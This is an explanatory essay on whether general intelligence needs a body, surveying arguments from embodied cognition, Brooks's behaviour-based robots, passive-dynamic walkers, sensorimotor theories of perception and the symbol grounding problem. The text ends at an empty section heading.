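# Does general intelligence need a body? Embodiment, sensory experience and upkeep

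## What it would mean for intelligence to need a body

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Humans are the only undisputed example, and all humans have bodies. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and roboticists disagree about whether any generally intelligent system would need a body, or whether minds just happen to have arisen in bodies so far. The disagreement matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, because the leading candidates today are language models. These are neural networks that learn by predicting text, often with images, sound or video added, and they have no limbs.

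In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models are already generally intelligent, and attributed the demand for a body to a bias that people seem to apply only to machines. Two months later, in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) described the opposite view of a team of neuroscientists led from the University of Southern California, who think the next generation of AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and more safely. These positions may conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues were talking about the ability to move, and a "sense of embodiment" could be something else.

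The question has no single answer because "body", "need" and "general intelligence" each have several meanings. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, the cognitive scientist Ziemke (2003) observed that many of his colleagues agreed that cognition must be embodied but agreed very little on what kind of body an artificial intelligence would need.

### A ladder of claims

The claims form a ladder, on which each step demands more than the one below it. Intelligence needs:

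1. **Information that originally came from sensing**, possibly by others. A language model that has learned only from text meets this condition, because people saw, touched and measured things and wrote down what they found.
2. **Senses of its own.** A language model with a live camera feed meets it. The symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how a symbol comes to be about anything in the world, is a common reason for asking this much.
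3. **A sensorimotor loop**, the cycle in which what an agent senses guides its action and its action changes what it senses next. The body and its world may be virtual, so a program that steers a character through a video game qualifies.
4. **A physical body.** Herbert, a robot that the roboticist Rodney Brooks built to wander a laboratory at MIT and clear away empty soda cans, had one.
5. **A body that must maintain itself.** A bacterium keeps its internal conditions within workable limits (homeostasis) and continually produces its own parts and boundary (autopoiesis). A robot that waits for a technician does neither.
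6. **A body much like a human one**, in its form and in its needs. Only human beings clearly qualify.

Evidence for a modest claim about embodiment does not support a more demanding one. If language models make mistakes because they lack contact with the world, that is a reason to give them a camera, and perhaps a robotic arm, but not a metabolism.

Each claim is also about what is necessary for intelligence, not what is sufficient. The loosest notion of embodiment in Ziemke's survey requires only that a system and its environment can each change the other's state. Tom Quick and colleagues, who proposed it, accepted that a granite outcrop in Antarctica then counts as embodied, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. At the demanding end, where embodiment requires a living body, Ziemke noted that all living things have one, so it cannot explain what is special about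 human thought.

Near the top, the order is partly conventional. Ziemke treated organism-like form and life as separate requirements, because a humanoid robot has roughly the right shape but isn't alive, while a bacterium is alive but lacks the shape. He knew of no machine with a living body in his sense, but he allowed that future machines made from self-repairing materials might have one. Few people argue outright that intelligence requires a human-like body. On the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner commented on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the *Nature* article. He doubted that any serious expert holds this view, and remarked that many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent.

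### Three distinctions about need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* uses a scone to explain the difference between a cause and a constituent. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. On a causal claim, the body helps to produce or develop intelligence, as the oven helps the scone rise. On a constitutive claim, the body is part of what intelligence is, like the baking powder in the scone. The difference matters for machines because causes often have substitutes. If a body is only a cause of intelligence, data, simulation or careful design might replace it, but a body that is part of intelligence would be harder to do without.

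One argument for the constitutive claim is based on how closely thinking interacts with things outside the brain. The philosopher Andy Clark gives the example of a person who scribbles, reads the scribble and thinks something new because of it. He concludes that the paper is part of the system that does the thinking. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that interacting with a process does not make a thing part of it. A spinning bowling ball interacts with the alley, but the spinning does not extend into the floor. Defenders reply that they meant only interactions that feed back into the process, which would include the paper but not the sound of the pencil.

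Another argument appeals to function. Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they count it as part of his mind. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Shapiro has pointed out that this reasoning is awkward for anyone who thinks bodies are essential. If only function counts, the material that performs it is irrelevant, and a machine without a body could in principle do whatever the body contributes.

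A second distinction is between what a mind needs in order to develop and what it needs in order to work once it has developed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a study in which the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith followed four infants from the age of three weeks to one year as they learned to reach for toys. Gabriel flapped his arms wildly and had to learn to control the movement. Hannah, a quieter child, had to find enough force to lift her arm off her lap. Each found a solution by trial and error with a particular body, and Thelen thinks that an infant's first categories grow out of such learning. The observations support her account of how reaching develops much better than her idea that thought develops from it. Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without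 any loss of intelligence. His case is evidence against the idea that an adult needs to move in order to think, but not against Thelen's idea, because Hawking grew up with a working body. The two needs are easier to separate in machines, because engineers can copy what a network learned inside a robot onto a server that has no robot attached.

Third, a claim may be true of humans but not of every possible mind. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson hold that people build abstract concepts from bodily ones by metaphor. In their view, people have the concept *up* because they stand upright, and so they describe happiness as being in high spirits. *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (Shapiro, 2007) discusses their example of a spherical being that lives outside any gravitational field, for which *up* could have no meaning. If they are right, the sphere would lack the human concept of happiness,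 though Shapiro notes that it might still conceive of happiness in other terms. We could not conclude from this whether it could learn physics or run a business.

### Three themes in embodied cognition

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from embodied cognition, a family of research programmes. They share no doctrine except the belief that mainstream cognitive science, which treats thinking as computation in the brain, has underrated the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the work into three themes, some of which bear on AI much more than others.

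*Conceptualization* is the thesis that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently. Lakoff and Johnson defend this view, and some experiments appear to support it. Edmiston and Lupyan found that visual interference made people worse at answering whether a swan has a beak, which calls on visual knowledge, but not whether it lays eggs. Critics reply that a mental picture of a swan may only accompany the concept without being part of its meaning. For AI, the thesis implies that a machine without a human body would have concepts somewhat unlike ours. Ziemke's example is a robot with no gripper, which on this view could hardly understand what it is to grasp an idea. Concluding that such a machine would lack general intelligence requires the further premise that a system must generalize as humans do in order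 to cope in a human world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for something close to that premise.

*Replacement* is the thesis that science should give up the notions of symbol, representation and inference and explain thinking in other terms. Tim van Gelder's model was the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning balls rise and close the steam valve; as it slows, they fall and open it. This keeps the speed steady, and in van Gelder's view the device does it without representing or calculating anything. Of the three themes, replacement challenges AI most directly, because if thinking is not computation, then running a program is not thinking. It is also the theme whose evidence falls furthest short of its claim. Its best-known successes include models of finger-wagging and infant stepping, but people can also think about things they have never interacted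 with, such as unicorns. A milder version discards rule-governed symbols but keeps representations. It has roots in connectionism, the study of networks of simple connected units. Connectionism helped inspire embodied cognition, but it also underlies language models, which are networks of this kind and have no bodies.

*Constitution* is the claim that the cognitive system includes the body and perhaps parts of the world. It bears on AI only if it holds for every mind, because even if human thinking includes the hands, some other kind of thinking might not need them.

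### How a definition can settle the answer in advance

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Later definitions of AGI dropped the physical tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the change to the difficulty machines had with handling objects. Once it was clear that this difficulty would last, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

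Ng (2026), an AI researcher, proposes a test of that last kind in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, which is either a machine or a skilled professional. The candidate has a computer with a web browser and video-call software. It might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Ng likens the set-up to remote work without a webcam.

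The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a house it had not been in before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a version by Ben Goertzel and colleagues in which the robot must find the coffee machine, work out the buttons and find the coffee in a cabinet. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives a fuller version, in which the robot starts outside the front door and must first explain itself to the householder.

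Choosing a test for general intelligence can settle by definition whether a system needs a physical body while it works, but that shows nothing about minds. Ng's test doesn't require a body, but the coffee test does because the system has to lift the pot. Ng's test still leaves open some ways intelligence might need a body. The candidate acts on a screen and the screen changes in response, which is a thin sort of sensorimotor loop, and it could turn out that no system learns to do such work without having had a body.

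The coffee test can be run without requiring the machine to have hands. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person followed instructions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. The model made three mistakes from which it could not recover without human help. The author guesses that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to do the task, which gives one failure for every 2.3 minutes of human work. The author calls this estimate very noisy, and it is based on only one cup of coffee. But because a person did the physical work, poor dexterity cannot explain the failures. This kind of test therefore addresses the disputed question more directly than one a robot can fail by dropping the jug.

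Other definitions fall between these tests. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", so the need for a body depends on how much of that work is physical. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) held that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate name, physical AGI, for systems that also act reliably in the physical world across many domains, which at least makes clear whether physical ability is included. Chen and colleagues started from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then set motor abilities aside as inessential. Daniel Story objected in the discussion at Daily Nous that a definition based on human abilities can hardly treat it as bias when critics count motor control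 among them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining tasks need a body.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence, as defined here, is about what a system can do. A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. The DeepMind proposal does not require consciousness for AGI, and most tests of AGI could not detect it.

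Some of the best-known arguments for the importance of the body concern only consciousness. When the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote that his existence as subjectivity was one with his existence as a body, he was describing what it is to be a subject of experience. Sensorimotor enactivism, the theory that perceiving consists in skilful exploration, is likewise meant to explain the character of perceptual experience. Even if only a living body can feel anything, a machine without feelings might still be able to learn any job it was given. To show that general intelligence needs a body, an argument of this kind needs the extra premise that general intelligence requires experience.

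The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, argues without appealing to consciousness that performance is not enough for intelligence. An enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible typed input, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks it matters how a system arrives at its answers. Someone who agrees can accept that a bodiless machine passes every test and still deny that it is intelligent. To conclude that intelligence needs a body, though, they would have to show that the right way of arriving at answers involves one.

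### Two claims about upkeep

A further claim is that an artificial general intelligence would need a body about as fault-prone as a human one, with similar needs for energy, repair, replacement parts and attention. In one version, vulnerability helps make a mind intelligent, because a system that can break down or die has something at stake in what it does. In the other, vulnerability doesn't contribute to intelligence, but any body versatile enough for general work will in practice break often.

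## The case that intelligence needs a body that acts

People who think that intelligence needs a body that acts usually begin with everyday skills that few people can explain. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began criticizing AI research in the 1960s, gave the example of how far apart people stand when they talk. The right distance depends on whether the room is noisy, whether the two are friends and whether one of them has a cold. Most adults get it right without knowing they learned it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that all intelligent behaviour rests on skills like this, and that a computer working from rules and facts could not have them.

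Dreyfus argues that relying on rules alone leads to a regress. A programmer could write a rule for conversational distance, but it would have exceptions, and the rules for deciding when those exceptions apply would have exceptions too. People avoid the regress because at some point they stop applying rules and respond to the situation as it strikes them. In Dreyfus's view, what matters in a situation stands out to people because they have bodies with particular abilities and needs, and long practice in using them. A computer with a million stored facts would first have to work out which ones were relevant.

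In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart added an account of how skills develop. A learner driver follows the instructor's rule to change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule. On this account, a program built from rules will never reach expertise. The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, who had to add up numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong chess doesn't depend on deliberate analysis, though one player in a few games is thin evidence. It doesn't show that strong chess depends on a body, and chess programs without bodies now beat the best human players.

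In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, objected to settling questions about machines by introspection. The cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, uses fluent translators to illustrate why introspection misleads. They don't notice themselves matching words in one language with words in another, yet no reasonable account of what they do could leave out their ideas and beliefs. An expert who is unaware of following rules may still be doing something a computer could do.

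The regress also applies only to programs that run on written rules. Language models learn from examples instead, but Dreyfus had an argument about such systems too. In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he pointed out that a learner can generalize from any set of examples in many ways, and that the sensible way depends on what the learner needs and can do. He thought a neural network would need human-like needs and emotions, and a human-like body that can be injured, to generalize from its own experience as people do. But a network might learn what people consider similar from the written record of their judgements, rather than from its own experience.

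### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks came to a similar view by building robots. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the world, planned a series of actions in the model and then carried them out. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA funded an autonomous vehicle to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs tried to reconstruct the road in three dimensions from camera images, and the results were often badly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University succeeded by giving up the reconstruction. Their programs found the road in the image and steered to stay on it.

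In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) turned this kind of shortcut into a principle. He divided a robot's control into activities, each with its own connection to the sensors and motors, so that perception could lead to action without going through a central model. The world serves as its own model, because a robot that can look at a chair again doesn't need to remember where the chair was.

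His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control:

| Layer | What it senses | What it does | How it overrides the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Sonar echoes from nearby objects | Stops if something is directly ahead, and otherwise moves away from whatever is close | It is the lowest layer |
| Wander | Nothing new | Picks a random heading every ten seconds or so | Replaces Avoid's heading with one that combines the random heading and the need to keep clear of objects |
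| Explore | Distant open space, and the robot's own movement | Picks a distant place and heads for it | Replaces Wander's random heading with its own |

All the layers run at once, and each is a network of simple circuits that pass small numbers to one another. A higher layer takes control by briefly replacing or blocking a message in the layer below. When it stops, the lower layer carries on as before. If a person steps in front of Allen while it is heading for a far corner, Avoid turns the robot aside, and Explore measures how far it has strayed and corrects the heading, so no part of the program has to revise a plan.

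Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans, had even less memory. Jonathan Connell programmed it to store nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours could not send one another messages. A laser scanner steered the robot until something can-shaped was in front of the arm, but the arm received no signal that a can was there. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when an object broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert would therefore carry off a can that a person handed it, just as if it had found the can itself. To get home, it followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It used one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when it held a can.

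Herbert looked as if it had a map and a plan, though it had neither. It picked up cans more than a hundred times in tests, but it completed the whole routine in only one final demonstration. The main obstacle was mechanical, because the robot's chips came loose from their sockets at least once every 15 minutes on average.

Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and produced reasoning and language only at the very end. He inferred that seeing and moving are the hard part, and that the rest comes fairly easily once they are in place. Kirsh instead attributes the rapid late progress to language, which lets people store precise information and pass it on, and to culture, which spreads abilities much faster than genes do. The history of AI supports only the first half of Brooks's inference. Seeing and handling objects did turn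 out to be hard for machines, but language models learned to write programs and solve mathematical problems without mastering either first.

Brooks had two reasons for insisting on a physical body. The first was the grounding problem again: symbols in a machine mean nothing unless they connect to the world at some point. The second was that designers of simulations tend to leave out the difficulties that would defeat their programs, while a real corridor includes them all. But this second reason concerns how to test intelligence fairly, not what intelligence requires, and a fair test need not involve a robot. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experimenting in them takes less money and effort. A program working in an operating system can make mistakes with real consequences, such as deleting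 the wrong file.

### Tasks about things that are not there

In a paper in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's, Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of skilled activity needs no reasoning, and used a jigsaw puzzle to explain why. The player needs no plan, because a piece either fits a gap or doesn't, and a correct piece never blocks a later one. The pieces on the table provide all the information the player needs. If several look right, the player can try one to find out which corner matters.

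Brooks's method should work, Kirsh argued, wherever an agent can perceive enough to choose an action that won't cause trouble later. He listed five kinds of activity that don't meet this condition:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour has to be predicted;
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers;
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as in following a new recipe or taking advice;
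- solving a problem before acting, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs;
- creative activities, such as conversation and music, that nothing in the surroundings dictates.

When someone makes tea for guests, perception may be enough to guide the pouring and stirring, but they also have to work out how many cups to bring and whether the stack on the tray will topple on the way to the parlour. Kirsh thought this takes concepts, by which he meant the ability to find what different things have in common and to combine those ideas in new thoughts. Without concepts, a robot also has trouble applying its existing skills to new objects. If its grasping routine depends on the red streak and shiny surface of a Coke can, the routine won't help it pick up a coffee cup.

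Brooks's best answer was Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in his laboratory. Toto wandered around offices following walls and furniture. When it detected a landmark, such as a corridor, an unused circuit began to represent that landmark and formed links to the circuits for neighbouring ones. To send Toto back to a landmark, a higher layer excited the circuit for that place. The excitation spread along the links, adding up the length of the path, until it reached the circuit for Toto's current position with a recommended direction of travel. Toto had no central map or separate planner, but it could still head for a place it could not see. Brooks claimed in *New Approaches to Robotics* that work of this kind had demonstrated representations, plans and goals that were not used in the traditional ways.

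Toto shows that a robot of Brooks's type can deal with something absent, but only with places it had already visited, and all it could do was navigate. It could not use a hint from someone with a different view of the building, or work out what would happen if a corridor were closed next week. Dreyfus, who might have been an ally, complained in a 2007 paper that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant. Brooks acknowledged in 1991 that nobody could yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems. He rejected the suggestion that it would need to be combined with conventional reasoning, but many later robots did combine the two, using reactive layers for fast control and a planner above them.

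Brooks and Kirsh disagreed less about representation than it seemed. Brooks objected to central, symbolic models but accepted partial ones, while Kirsh allowed that a system might have concepts without containing anything we would recognize as a symbol. Their disagreement also leaves open whether intelligence needs a body. A system could do much of the work on Kirsh's list with its sensors switched off, provided it had somehow acquired the right concepts.

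### Work that a body's shape can do

A controller has less to compute if the body's shape and weight produce some of the movement. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. While one leg carries the weight, the machine tips forward over it like an upside-down pendulum, and the other leg swings forward like an ordinary one. Then the swinging foot lands and the legs change roles. The machine loses some energy at each landing and regains it by going downhill. This also corrects small errors, because a step that is slightly too fast loses more energy than usual when the foot lands, and the next few steps gradually return to normal. A conventional robot needs a computer to measure its joints and adjust them many times a second, whereas McGeer's machines stay steady because of the length and weight of their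 legs and the curve of their feet.

Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described a walker for level ground, built at Cornell University, in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005). Small motors power a push from the ankles, which replaces the pull of gravity on the slope. The sensors detect only whether a foot is touching the ground, and the computer does little more than switch the motors on and off once per step. To compare the walker with other robots, they used the cost of transport:

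cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance travelled)

The Cornell walker scored about 0.2, roughly the same as a person. Honda's humanoid Asimo scored an estimated 3.2, sixteen times as much.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Asimo could also turn and climb stairs, while the Cornell walker could only walk forwards. This matters for general intelligence because a body shape that makes one task easy may be useless for another. Asimo could also walk, using more computation and motor power where its shape didn't help. The walkers therefore show that a well-suited body reduces the effort of walking, but not that walking is impossible without one.

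Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese and colleagues asked whether a body's design affects how fast a creature learns. For *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), they evolved simulated creatures with round heads and jointed, tube-shaped limbs. Each creature learned to control its body by trial and error, then competed in a group of four. The winner produced an offspring with a mutation, such as an extra limb or a joint with a different range of motion. Offspring inherited the body but had to learn to control it from scratch. Some populations evolved on flat ground and others on terrain with hills, steps and rubble. A third set evolved on the rough terrain and had to push a box to a target.

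Bodies that evolved in the most demanding environment did better than those that evolved on flat ground on most of eight new tasks, which included climbing a slope and moving a ball. The gap widened when the creatures had only a fifth of the usual training. Within about ten generations, the average time the creatures needed to reach a given level of skill also fell by half, even though selection rewarded only performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues traced this faster learning to bodies that were more stable and used energy more efficiently.

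This is the best experimental evidence here that a body can contribute to learning, although the bodies were simulated. Every task involved movement, so a learner without a body could not have taken part. The experiment therefore compared only better bodies with worse ones, and it doesn't show whether a good body would help with learning algebra.

### Perceiving as something one does

In *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, using practical knowledge of how sensations change as one moves. When a person steps towards a tree, its image grows. When the eyes turn left, the whole scene slides to the right across the field of view. Sounds change in other ways. Turning the head alters the difference between what reaches the two ears, but closing the eyes has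 no effect. O'Regan and Noë think these patterns distinguish seeing from hearing. They reject the intuitive view that seeing happens before action, with the brain building a detailed copy of the scene from the image the eyes deliver and the person then deciding what to do.

If O'Regan and Noë are right, a system that only receives images lacks something essential to perception, however many images it receives. A camera bolted to a wall records how things look when they move, but not how they look when the observer moves. A network could learn many of those patterns from film shot with a moving camera, because the footage records the effects of the movement. But O'Regan and Noë are talking about a skill in using the patterns, which the network would not have practised.

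O'Regan and Noë's own example shows that the skill may require little body. A missile chasing an aeroplane can speed up, which makes the aeroplane's image grow, or turn, which shifts the image, and its guidance system is tuned to these changes. They don't conclude that missiles are visually aware, because in their view awareness also involves using this mastery in thought and planning. So the theory treats movement as part of perceiving but assumes thought without explaining it. To argue from the theory that general intelligence needs a body, one would still have to show that thought depends on this active kind of perception.

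### The argument in current AI research

As language models improved, AI researchers revived the case for a body. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that AGI requires embodiment and that an embodied demonstration is the most convincing way to prove that a system has AGI. For them, the environment can be virtual or physical, as long as the agent senses and moves in it.

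One of their arguments is that people want AGI largely for general-purpose robots, which have bodies. This applies only to robots, and Tan and Jaiswal themselves call it perhaps their least interesting argument. Their argument about planning is better. A system can't plan a route through a building without understanding what makes a route feasible, including headroom and how much weight the floor can take. But architects can look up floor loads without learning them from physical experience, so a planner needs information about bodies and buildings but might get it without having a body.

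They also argue that language gives only an interpretation of reality. A person asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat can say that it is the right shade of yellow, but that explanation ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that colour without getting ill. This is a good point about where knowledge comes from. However, it was mostly other people who ate those bananas, and someone who has never tried one can still use what they found out.

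Tan and Jaiswal predicted that most discerning researchers would not be convinced that a system was generally intelligent until it had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. Young children manage everyday life without being rebooted or redesigned, whereas the language models of 2023 invented facts and did badly on tests of common sense. The prediction now looks weaker, since Chen and colleagues declared in 2026 that language models were already generally intelligent without any such trial. It also fits badly with Tan and Jaiswal's own definition, which counts virtual environments as embodiment. If only the real world is unpredictable enough to reveal general intelligence, virtual environments should not be enough.

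Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop that neuroscientists and AI researchers held in August 2025. They hypothesize that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. They define an embodied system as one that is autonomous, stays in continual feedback with its surroundings and keeps its identity over time. It may be physical, biological or simulated. They expect an agent that explores and changes its environment to get the experience it needs to understand that environment, along with rewards and punishments that mean something to it.

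Fellous and colleagues accept that language models may already show what they call simulated general intelligence, and suggest that a body may be the key to actual general intelligence. If general intelligence is an ability to learn and perform, this distinction is unclear, because a simulated proof of a theorem is still a proof, even though a simulated flight doesn't take anyone anywhere. The distinction would make sense if the simulated kind failed at tasks the actual kind could do, and those failures would be the evidence for it.

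### Every known example has a body

Fellous and colleagues support their hypothesis by calling humans and animals "proofs by existence". They point out that the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses or chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence* (2019), had similarly argued from the fact that brains have always evolved in bodies that interact with the world to survive.

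Humans show that a system with a body can be generally intelligent, but they don't show whether a system without one can be. The lack of bodiless examples in nature doesn't help answer that question. Evolution works on organisms, which all have bodies, so every intelligent creature it produces will have a body whether or not intelligence needs one. If the lack of bodiless examples showed that general intelligence needs a body, the lack of examples without DNA would show that it needs DNA.

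Fellous and colleagues prefer to describe intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. As they say, many animals qualify, but the word "organism" rules out anything else by definition. For centuries, every chess player had a body and had spent a childhood moving around in the world before learning the game, yet neither turned out to be necessary for playing it well. General intelligence may be different, but the reason would have to be something about general intelligence itself, not the fact that everyone who has had it so far had a body.

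Existing minds are still a reasonable guide to what to try. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) modelled a humanoid robot on people because humans are the only systems that everyone accepts as intelligent. An engineer who doesn't know which features of a working design matter may sensibly copy many of them. Kremelberg partly acknowledges that this position is easier to defend, allowing that embodied experience may be an efficient way to give a machine meaningful symbols even if it isn't the only way. Yet he concludes that the evidence from humans probably applies to all agents, and that an artificial body should be as similar as possible to a human one.

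### How far up the ladder the arguments reach

Most of these arguments are for the third step, a sensorimotor loop, even when the people making them talk about bodies. O'Regan and Noë's theory requires movements with predictable effects on sensation, which a simulated camera in a simulated room can provide. The creatures that Gupta and colleagues evolved were simulated. Tan and Jaiswal count virtual bodies as bodies, and so do Fellous and colleagues. The banana argument supports only the first step, because experience that other people wrote down would satisfy it.

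Brooks's demand for a physical robot belongs on the fourth step. His case is strongest as advice about research, since a real room exposes mistakes that a simulation might hide. The Cornell walker is on the same step, but it shows that a physical body can reduce the energy needed for walking, not that thinking requires one.

Dreyfus and Kremelberg argue for a human-like body. Dreyfus at least explains that a machine would need one to find the same things relevant that people do. His argument works best for a machine that must learn this from its own experience, and he thought such a machine would also need to be vulnerable to injury. Fellous and colleagues also expect rewards and punishments to mean something to an embodied agent, and they suggest building in ways to sense painful stimuli and avoid damage. Most of the other arguments for an acting body don't require that anything matter to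 the machine. Brooks wired his robot Allen to avoid walls, for example, but a collision would not have mattered to Allen.

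## The case that understanding needs rich sensory experience

Some critics of language models think a system has to see, hear and touch the world to understand it, though they would not insist that it have legs or hands. They give two reasons, which people often treat as one. The first is that if a model has learned only how words go with other words, its words are not about anything. The second is that text carries too little information about the physical world, and children get far more through their eyes. These problems would need different remedies. A few photographs might be enough to connect the word "egg" with eggs. Years of video might teach a system how eggs roll and break, but still not settle whether it means anything by the word.

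### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem of how words get their meaning with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up an unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in something like this way, but Harnad thought they could do it only because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. Someone with no first language would keep looking up words without ever learning what they meant.

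In Harnad's view, a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Its programmers know that one symbol stands for horses and another for stripes, but the program has only rules for combining them. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how meaning could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Grounding is the missing connection between a symbol and the thing it is about.

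*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the dictionary example precise by treating a dictionary as a network in which each word links to the words that define it. Because the definitions are ultimately circular, nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone. But a reader who already knows a certain core of words can learn all the others from definitions. So direct experience may have to supply only part of a vocabulary. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

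*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains how Harnad proposed to supply that core. The senses produce a rough copy of whatever is in front of them, which lets the system tell one input from another. The system then reduces its copies of horses to the features that horses have in common, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. These names are the basic symbols, and combining them produces the rest of the language. Harnad expected a neural network to learn the categories and a symbolic program to combine the names.

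Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rule book to answer notes in Chinese so well that people outside took him for a speaker, though he understood none of it. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle's criticism also covered neural networks, whereas Harnad was criticizing only symbolic programs and thought their problem could be solved. Searle and Harnad also disagree about sensors. Searle thought that connecting cameras and microphones to the room would only give the person inside more meaningless marks, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. Anyone who thinks sensory experience would help a computer to understand therefore has to side with Harnad on this point.

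Harnad has since become less hopeful about cameras, at least for language models. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), he argued in 2024 that training a model on pictures as well as text only replaces the Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-to-image one, because the network encodes the pictures statistically too. But the optic nerve also carries coded pulses rather than pictures, so encoding an image can't deprive it of meaning. A better test would be Harnad's original one, whether the system can use the image to pick out horses it has not seen before.

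### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict most of B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

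Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies with something like "cool idea", and A is satisfied. One day a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system with only the words cannot learn this link, and that A had supplied the meaning of the octopus's earlier replies herself.

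The octopus story combines a prediction about performance with a claim about meaning. The prediction depends on how little the octopus has to read. Two castaways might never mention bears, whereas language models have learned from hunting manuals, survival guides and accounts of bear attacks, and current ones give sensible advice on what to do in one. Bender and Koller could maintain their claim about meaning however good the advice was. But that claim is less relevant if general intelligence means the ability to perform tasks, because good advice would save A even if the adviser did not understand it.

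Even Bender and Koller's claim about meaning does not imply that a system needs a body. They also imagine a model trained on all published Java code but given no examples of what the programs do when they run, and they doubt that it could work out a program's output. Examples of inputs and outputs would supply what the model lacks, and a digital environment can provide them without a camera.

### Abstract ideas and bodily ones

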